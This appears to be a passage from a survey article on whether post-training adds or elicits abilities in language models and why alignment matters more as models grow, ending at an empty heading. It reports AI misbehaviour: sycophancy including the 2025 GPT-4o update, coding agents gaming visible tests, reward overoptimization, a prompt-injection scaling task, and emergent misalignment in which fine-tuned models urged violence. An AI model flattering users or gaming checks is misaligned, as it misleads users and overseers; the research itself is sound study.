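GPT-4's exam scores hardly changed with preference training, which suggests that pretraining had already provided most of the ability those exams measure. Some researchers think that post-training in general adds little ability and instead makes the useful things a base model can already do its default behavior. Others think it can give a model abilities the base model lacked, especially through long reinforcement learning.

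The answer affects when developers should test for dangerous abilities. If post-training mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, testers could look for the dangerous ones there, and training the model to refuse leaves them in place. If post-training adds abilities, a harmless base model can become dangerous later, so testers have to keep checking as training continues.

### LIMA and its thousand examples

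In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the selection view the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment teaches it which formats to use when interacting with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to align a model.

In "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment", researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on 1,000 prompts with good answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, took 50 from a research dataset and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The examples totaled about 750,000 tokens, less than a millionth of LLaMA-65B's pretraining text.

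Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65% of the time against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. GPT-4 still won more than half of its comparisons, but LIMA beat text-davinci-003 without the RLHF that model had received. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples.

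Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve its answers, but filtering the examples for quality raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

The best evidence that training after pretraining brings out existing ability comes from a small test of conversation. LIMA was first trained only on single questions and answers, and in live chats it failed on 15 of 42 turns. With 30 example conversations added to its training data, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations are surely too few to teach a model from scratch how to keep track of a discussion.

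LIMA was weaker on safety. Only 13 of its training examples dealt with harmful requests, and it responded safely to just 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. In one case, the user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog without being noticed, and LIMA recommended a medicine.

### Assistants made from a prompt

Askell and colleagues had already made base models behave like assistants with a long prompt of invented conversations. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues examined how tuning changes a model's output token by token. They had a tuned model, such as Llama-2-chat, answer 1,000 requests. For each token in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer up to that point, then checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice.

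The base model ranked the tuned model's token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". Names, numbers and other facts were mostly the same, and the two models agreed more as the answer went on.

These percentages probably understate the effect of tuning, because the base model was always continuing text that the tuned model had begun, and a single early token can determine the rest of a reply. Suppose a tuned model starts its reply to a dangerous request with "sorry", where the base model would have started with a list of steps. After that opening, both models may choose the same token at nearly every point in the refusal, even though the base model would not have refused on its own.

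Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without tuning. Their prompt, called URIAL, contained general instructions and three worked examples, about 1,000 tokens in total. In one example, the assistant answered a question about renewable energy with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a summary. In another, it declined to help torture a friend who had stolen money, and offered sympathy and better ideas instead. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the resulting answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

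| Model | Base model, no examples | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, average | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-7B, safety only | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, average | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B, average | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama-2-70B, safety only | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

With the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples did slightly better than the developers' tuning. The base model scored 1.50 or 4.96 on safety with the same parameters, depending on the prompt, so it could both refuse and comply.

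Other tests were less favourable to URIAL. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reported that open models, with or without URIAL, remained weak at coding and mathematics, and recommended tuning for such tasks. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared URIAL with official tuned models on MT-Bench, the set of conversational questions with follow-ups. URIAL was competitive on opening questions, but matched the tuned version only for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, both used in the original study. It did much worse on follow-up questions, perhaps because its examples contain no follow-ups.

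### Style is easier to copy than skill

The reputations of LIMA and URIAL rest on judges' comparisons of answers, and judges can mistake good style for good content. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained, like Alpaca, to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters liked these models because their answers were fluent, confident and well organised. But the answers were less factual than ChatGPT's, and broad imitation did not improve scores on Natural Questions and sometimes lowered them.

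*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) compared two copies of Llama-3-8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| | Trained on LIMA's examples | Trained on worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on GSM8K | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o preferred this model's answer | 84.4% | 0.24% |

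GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that solved fewer than a third as many problems as the other. This kind of preference test can't show whether a thousand general examples bring out a model's full ability.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes of models trained on more and more solutions. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full set of 7,500. Across mathematics, coding and questions that combine several facts, accuracy P followed a power law in the number of examples D:

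$$P\propto D^{1/b}.$$

If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would raise accuracy by a factor of about 1.6, until it approached 100%.

They concluded that the superficial alignment hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. The results rule out the claim that a few examples bring a model to its best performance, but they don't rule out selection, because a model may need thousands of examples to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. One of their results looks like selection. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's supposed training cutoff, and the base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. A copy trained to recall relevant facts before answering got 32%, although its extra training contained no news from after the cutoff. Unless the additional correct answers were good guesses, whatever produced them must have been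 in the base model.

### How much information does adaptation take?

Much of this disagreement comes from vague terms. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced "superficial" with a quantity that they could estimate. Let θ be a model's parameters, T a task and δ a target score. They defined the complexity of the task, given the model, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that score:

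$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\text{length}(P):\text{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

The program may contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a set of changes to the parameters, all of which count towards its length. URIAL's three examples and LIMA's thousand can therefore be compared by the same measure. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model.

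The team tested three open base models, which scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

They also compared models at different stages of training. With random parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 scored no higher than 1.1% on GSM8K with any program they tried. After pretraining, the best program reached 67.6%. The program needed to get the best score from a pretrained model could be megabytes or even gigabytes long. After post-training, about a kilobyte was enough, and longer programs made little difference. In their account, pretraining makes good performance possible, and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

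Post-training also raised the best score, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. That gain wouldn't obviously be expected if post-training only brought out abilities the base model already had. But the developers had included GSM8K's training problems in post-training, which may explain part of the gain. The search may also have missed better programs for the base model. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so every figure is an upper bound.

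The definition counts a program's length but not its running time, which matters for reinforcement learning. A few lines of code can start weeks of trial and error. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet a program can learn far more than those rules by playing against itself. A short program is therefore good evidence that adaptation needs little outside information, but not that the model learns nothing new while the program runs.

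### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually clean experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started with a base model of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and trained it by reinforcement learning to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked solutions.

For each question in mathematics, coding or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked whether each was right, for instance by comparing a number or running some code, and added a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because a model in long training tends to find ways to fool them. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward r with the others in its group:

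$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of 16 answers are right and only correctness counts, each right answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same, so the question has no effect on training.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and without being given examples, it began to check its work and try other approaches, often after writing "wait".

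DeepSeek then built R1, which also learned from example solutions and human-like preferences. In the last stage, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of which answers a judge prefers, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%, while its AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Preference training again improved the appeal of the answers much more than the model's ability to solve problems. Giving R1 examples in the prompt consistently made it worse, whereas examples had usually helped models since GPT-3.

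*DeepSeek-R1* attributes much of the jump on AIME to pretraining, even though the jump looks like a new ability. The base model had trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and on web pages containing answers from OpenAI's models, so it could already write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. The base model's average of 15.6% doesn't settle whether the ability was new, because the model might have solved a few problems every time or many problems occasionally.

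### Pass@k: giving the base model more attempts

To find out what a model can do now and then, testers let it try each problem k times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. This score is called pass@k. A model that succeeds on 5% of independent attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@100 of

$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%.$$

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The mathematics tests used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and similar tests covered coding and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter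 base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose the base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 5% of the time. Training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero.

| Average over both problems | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 12.5% | 45% |
| Pass@10 | 65% | 50% |
| Pass@100 | 99.7% | 50% |

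Training has made the model far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but has reduced the range of problems it can solve. In one of the team's training runs, the share of problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

With enough attempts, a model could reach the right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in coding, where passing a whole set of software tests by luck is nearly impossible. They also found that the base model assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, though they checked this on only two problems. Making the trained model's output more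 random did not close the gap.

Distillation from a stronger model had a different effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions outperformed its base model no matter how many attempts each was allowed. Those solutions contain methods the smaller model might never have produced, whereas a reward only indicates which of its own attempts worked.

### Can longer training go further?

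Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods and left open whether more training would change it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite, that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the problems are given in a planned order, called a curriculum.

The order of training problems could matter. Suppose a problem needs three separate steps, and the base model gets each one right 3% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 27 times in a million. Even with 1,000 attempts it has less than a 3% chance of success, so it would probably fail a pass@k test. Training on the problem directly would achieve almost nothing, because a group of 16 answers would hardly ever contain a right one. But if training on easier problems first raises the success rate on each step to 80%, the model will solve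 the full problem 51% of the time. Each stage of training only made existing behaviour more common, but the final model has an ability that no realistic test would have found in the base model.

So the two views conflict less than they seem to, and the results differ partly because researchers measured different things:

- DeepSeek reported the average success of a single attempt, which can rise a great deal through selection alone. Yue's team asked whether any of many attempts succeeded, which selection alone can't raise.
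- The amount of training varied. One of the coding models in Yue's study had 832 steps of reinforcement learning, against R1-Zero's 10,400. DeepSeek also doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens late in training, and accuracy jumped at that point.
- Example solutions from people or stronger models bring in outside information. Right-or-wrong rewards bring in very little, so any new ability has to come from the model's own attempts.

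For mathematics and code, there is strong evidence that fairly short training after pretraining brings out ability that small and medium-sized models already have. This evidence is a much weaker guide to the largest models, whose developers now spend far more on reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) supports the view that a few examples teach the form of an answer and reinforcement learning then improves the reasoning. But its experiments used a single model with 1 billion parameters, and it is a hypothesis that the result extends to larger models.

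### Forecasting the finished model from its base

If post-training mostly selects, tests of a base model should predict what it will be able to do later. Raghavendra and colleagues provide some support for this, finding that base models that were better at a task stayed ahead at every amount of fine-tuning data. A base model's pass@k also gives a rough ceiling for what selection could achieve in one attempt. The methods of 2025 fell well short of that ceiling, with six varieties of reinforcement learning all ending more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

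Neither result is enough to forecast a particular score. Van Adrichem and colleagues could forecast the performance of post-trained models, but they did so from smaller post-trained models in the same family, so they did not have to predict the effect of post-training itself. The three-step example shows how a ceiling measured on the base model could be too low. A safety team that relied on that ceiling would have to assume that later training had not built up any ability in stages.

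### What preference training changes inside

Sinha and colleagues examined how six preference-training methods changed a model's internal features, the patterns of activity that represent particular properties of a text. PPO and SimPO left these features largely unchanged, while DPO changed the direction of many shared features and ORPO weakened those related to preferences. The effects of a given method could also differ between model families.

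The classifier in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* could tell preferred from rejected answers even before this training began. This fits the selection view, though the models may have learned the distinction in instruction tuning rather than pretraining. The paper also cites two results relevant to finding hidden abilities. In one, DPO made toxic content harder to detect in a model's early layers and easier to detect in later ones. In the other, reinforcement learning on checkable problems changed the model's internal states in ways that made existing detectors less accurate, even where its behaviour appeared to have improved.

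## How greater ability raised the stakes for alignment

A bad summary from GPT-2 did little harm, because hardly anyone relied on it. By 2023 people were asking GPT-4 for programs, legal arguments and medical advice, and by 2026 developers were letting models operate computers with little supervision. Researchers have given four separate reasons why alignment matters more as models become more able:

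1. A general model does many tasks, so a single fault can affect all of them.
2. The rewards that developers use in training contain errors, and a more able model may exploit those errors more fully.
3. People can't reliably judge answers that they are unable to check.
4. A new model may have harmful abilities that nobody has thought to test, as Ganguli and colleagues warned in 2022.

The argument about reach holds even if models make fewer mistakes. If people give a model 1,000 tasks and it fails at 10% of them, it fails 100 times. If they trust its successor with 10,000 tasks and it fails at only 2%, it fails 200 times, and a failure probably does more harm on some of the new tasks. The other three arguments are predictions about how models and their supervisors behave, so researchers can test them.

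### Sycophancy and model size

Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear instead of what is correct. Raters may reward agreement, so sycophancy is a natural place to look for models exploiting errors in the reward.

In 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic asked models with up to 52 billion parameters about politics, philosophy and language research after the user had revealed an opinion. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Perez's team found more sycophancy in larger models, meaning that they repeated the user's opinion more often, and that RLHF did not reduce this and sometimes increased it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same study as finding that RLHF neither added nor removed sycophancy, so the effect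 of size was clearer than that of RLHF.

Wei's team found the same trend with size in PaLM. Going from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised sycophancy by 19.8%, and going to 540 billion raised it by another 10.0%. These were base models, so the sycophancy can't have come from training on human ratings. Wei's team had no firm explanation but suggested that larger models may be better at working out which answer matches the user's opinion. Instruction tuning raised sycophancy further, by 26.0% in the smallest model.

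Sycophancy also appeared on questions with a definite answer. When asked whether 1 + 1 = 956446, nearly all the instruction-tuned PaLM models disagreed almost every time. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor and agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree too. Further training on examples where the user's opinion had no bearing on the truth nearly eliminated this in the larger models, even though they had started out more sycophantic. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began to agree with every false sum, perhaps because it couldn't tell which claims in its training examples were true.

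Yao and colleagues report that a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist could not reproduce the original finding in 2023. On one of Perez's tests, OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy, and only the later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with the user.

Yao's team think that part of the disagreement comes from counting how often a model changes its answer. A model may keep its answer because the user's claim had little effect on it, or because it was very confident to begin with. They measured the two separately:

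$$\text{gap}=\ln p(\text{own answer})-\ln p(\text{suggested answer}),\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_{\text{before}}-\text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap it started with. Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.50 and the suggested one 0.25, a gap of 0.69 in log probability. After post-training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.03, a gap of 3.40. A push of 1 changes the base model's answer but not the post-trained model's, although the user's claim influenced both equally.

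With this method, they tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from base model to finished product, and found two kinds of sycophancy with different origins. The first kind, giving weight to a claim in the prompt, was already present in every base model, and the effect was stronger when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. The second kind, dropping an answer after the user objects to it, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained one. Pretraining and post-training therefore both contribute to sycophancy, and researchers who measure only one kind will attribute it to only one stage.

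Recent studies mostly find that larger models are harder to sway with a wrong claim. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy fell with size, though every model did worse when the user stated a wrong opinion. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) tested models on medical questions and found a clear fall in sycophancy across Qwen 3 models from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters and a weaker one in Llama 3. But in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.1 followed wrong hints on 8 of 100 hard arithmetic problems, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did. The paper suggests that justifying a wrong number takes some skill. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 followed wrong hints 24% to 32% of the time.

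The results by release date are less encouraging than those by parameter count. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that all the models it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend in either direction since 2024, even though models had become more able over that time.

### From biased ratings to the GPT-4o update

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a condition under which preference training makes sycophancy worse: agreeable answers must be more common among the model's high-reward answers than among its answers in general. Here is a small invented case. A user is wrong, and the model agrees half the time and corrects the user half the time. Raters give a reward of 1 to 60% of the agreeing answers and 40% of the corrections, and 0 to the rest. Ideal RLHF multiplies the probability of each rewarded answer by e^(1/β), which is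 about 7.4 if β is 0.5, so the new share of agreeing answers is

$$\frac{0.6\times7.4+0.4}{(0.6\times7.4+0.4)+(0.4\times7.4+0.6)}\approx 58\%.$$

With a weaker penalty, the share approaches 60%. A slight bias in the ratings was enough to increase flattery, even though no rater asked for it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tracked three sycophantic habits in a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model during reinforcement learning. The model became more likely to adjust its feedback on a text to suit the user's view of it, and to change its answers to fit the user's beliefs. There was no clear trend in how often it repeated a user's mistake.

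In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote, including plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Before the release, the model had done well in standard tests and in a trial with some users. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy.

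A change in the reward, rather than a larger model, caused the episode, so it is not evidence that sycophancy grows with size. It better supports the argument about reach, because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week for everything from homework to decisions about their health. A narrow program with the same fault would have done far less damage.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

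Perez also helped to organise the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The organisers received 99 submissions and tested them on several families of models, including some the contestants couldn't access, so that nobody could tailor a task to one family's quirks. Eleven submissions won a third prize of $5,000, but none met the criteria for a second prize or the grand prize. The tasks weren't hard for people, who agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

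McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by four likely causes:

- The model prefers text it has memorised to what the prompt asks for. Asked to repeat a sentence containing the misspelling "prios", larger models more often corrected it to "priors".
- The model imitates bad reasoning from its training text. One task tests whether it can infer that P is false when "if P then Q" is true and Q is false.
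- The prompt contains an easier task that the model does instead. When the team added "not" to ordinary quiz questions, larger models tended to answer the original question.
- The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading.

Hindsight Neglect belongs to the last group. The model has to decide whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds. Suppose a man has a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20. On average he loses $88, so taking the bet is a mistake even if he happens to win. In all the examples, the good bets win and the bad bets lose, so a model could learn to judge by the outcome alone. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so judging by the outcome gives the wrong answer.

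Many of these trends reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the eleven tasks, scores fell with size and then recovered. When the prompt included one worked example, scores didn't keep falling on any task. GPT-4 also reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect, but it still corrected the spelling mistake in an example that McKenzie's team published. They had GPT-4 results for only five tasks and didn't know its training compute, so GPT-4 can't be placed on the earlier curves.

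The recoveries help reconcile these results with those on flipped labels. McKenzie and colleagues found that larger models relied more on what they had learned in pretraining, while the largest PaLM was the most likely to follow labels that contradicted it. A model may first need enough capacity to learn the usual pattern, and then more to detect that the prompt overrides it, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

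Prompt Injection showed the opposite pattern, with performance improving with model size at first and then getting worse. In this task, the prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, and that text contains an instruction. A developer who had tested only the smaller models would have expected the larger ones to be safer. This supports the argument about untested abilities, because even the direction of a trend in small models may not hold in large ones.

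### Optimising an imperfect reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a developer can optimise against a flawed reward model before the answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which answers the larger model scored higher. When they optimised answers against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold reward rose to a peak and then fell.

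The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n: a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the answers from the original model's with

$$d=\sqrt{D_{KL}},\qquad D_{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With a and b as fitted constants, the gold reward follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

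In each formula, a is the initial benefit of following the proxy, and b is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit as d grows. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b). The next table uses a = 1 and two invented values of b.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold reward, b = 0.25 | Gold reward, b = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
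| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

When b is 0.25, picking from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than picking from 10. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, so developers could optimise against them for longer and reach a higher peak. The team chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

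The argument about ability depends on the size of the model that writes the answers. Gao and colleagues compared two such models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. This surprised the researchers, who had thought a larger model might exploit the proxy faster. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers warned that their formulas might fail for a model that could deliberately manipulate its reward model, which theirs could not do.

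Penalising distance from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this depended on their settings. Collecting fresh judgements during training should help more. Under some simplifying assumptions, splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × ln k to the final gold reward, where d is the model's total distance from the original and b is a fitted coefficient.

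Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also describes DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments of the answers used in place of the gold reward. In its experiments, smaller models relied more on crude features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao's team found that more comparisons help, but not by how much, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how many to buy.

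Studies of newer models give little support to the idea that ability makes cheating more common. A coding agent may cheat, for instance, by writing a program that passes the visible tests, and so earns the reward, but does not work in general. *SpecBench* (2026) compared scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores, presumably because they could write the program properly. No model closed the gap completely. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant change in cheating over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, cheating fell as ability rose. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more than other models on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of these.

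*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that also process images. Larger models, which have less need for shortcuts, exploited the reward less, and a better reward reduced this at every size. But the incentive to take shortcuts remained, and even with the better reward and clean data, the largest model still had an exploitation rate of 11.9%.

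### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

RLHF assumes that people can tell a good answer from a bad one. This assumption was already doubtful in 2021, when Anthropic's contractors seemed unable to tell its two largest models apart. Judging answers becomes harder still if a model writes a million lines of code that no one can follow.

Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a model far beyond them, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a weak model in place of the people. The experiment, at OpenAI, had three steps:

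1. They trained a small model on correct answers, then had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger base model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

If the larger model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better than the small one. The team measured how much of the difference it made up:

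$$\text{performance gap recovered}=\frac{\text{weak-to-strong}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}.$$

For example, the small model might get 60% right, and the large one 80% when trained on correct answers. If the large model gets 70% right when trained on the small model's labels instead, it has recovered half the gap, (70 − 60)/(80 − 60).

On 22 language-understanding tasks, a GPT-4 model trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. This was probably because the larger model already had a good grasp of the task from pretraining, so the faulty labels only had to indicate which task it was. Larger models trained this way were also less likely to copy their supervisor's mistakes, even though the training rewarded them for doing so.

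Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that made the student more confident in its own answers when they conflicted with the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example above, 80% recovery would bring the student's accuracy to 76%.

The results were much worse on the task closest to RLHF, learning which ChatGPT answers people prefer. The large model usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. At 10%, the student in the example would get 62% right, barely better than its supervisor. On chess puzzles, larger students recovered less of the gap than smaller ones with the same supervisor, and almost none with the weakest supervisors. Training a series of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess but not with preferences.

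Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability. Their experiment may even be too optimistic, for two reasons. The student models were trained on a great deal of text by people who could do the tasks well, and no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability. A future model may also be very good at predicting what human raters will say, which would make it more likely to copy their errors than GPT-4 was to copy a small model's. The experiment is the best support for the argument about supervision, but only by analogy, because it didn't test people checking work that was too hard for them.

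### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws and found that the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. For instance, it suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. They called this spread of a fault from one narrow task to many others emergent misalignment.

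The original rates depended heavily on the questions. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, wrote 240 new prompts and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. They then compared training on insecure code with training on secure code in 12 open models, to separate the effect of the code's flaws from that of extra training in general. They ran each comparison twice, with different random seeds. The table shows how much less aligned each model was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code, on a ten-point scale.

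| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base model | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B, base model | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | No consistent effect | No consistent effect |

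Only the two largest post-trained models became misaligned both times, and the strength of the effect correlated with model size (r = 0.67). Greater ability seems to have made alignment more fragile here. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment appeared late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of seven cases, a developer could have stopped training before it appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

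Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relation with size. They trained eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 datasets, including wrong financial advice and false mathematics, and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the subject of the training. Their score is the rise in the rate of misbehaviour as a share of the largest rise possible:

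$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}.$$

A rise from 20% to 40% would score 0.25. The average score was 0.57 for a Ministral model with 14 billion parameters, 0.31 for a Llama model with 70 billion and 0.24 for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion. Two of the newest models, with 31 billion and 27 billion parameters, scored 0.08 and almost zero. The near-zero score may be misleading because the fine-tuning method could reach only part of that model's unusual network. Some of Ministral's high score may also reflect a general loss of ability.

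The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Domingues and colleagues tested no model above 200 billion parameters, where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect consistently. After training on insecure code, the eight models Domingues and colleagues tested gave, on average, no misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions, which fits the weak results for smaller models in the table. Their higher scores came mostly from other training data and from questions that were more probing. Small models can also become broadly misaligned, and whether large models become misaligned more easily probably depends on the training data.

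Other work suggests the effect is more general and easier to undo. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with reinforcement learning and in models without safety training. They traced it largely to an internal feature associated with toxic characters, and restored the model's behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the misalignment and the recovery were very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, and suggested that these surface properties explain part of what earlier studies had measured.

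### Faults that shrink with scale

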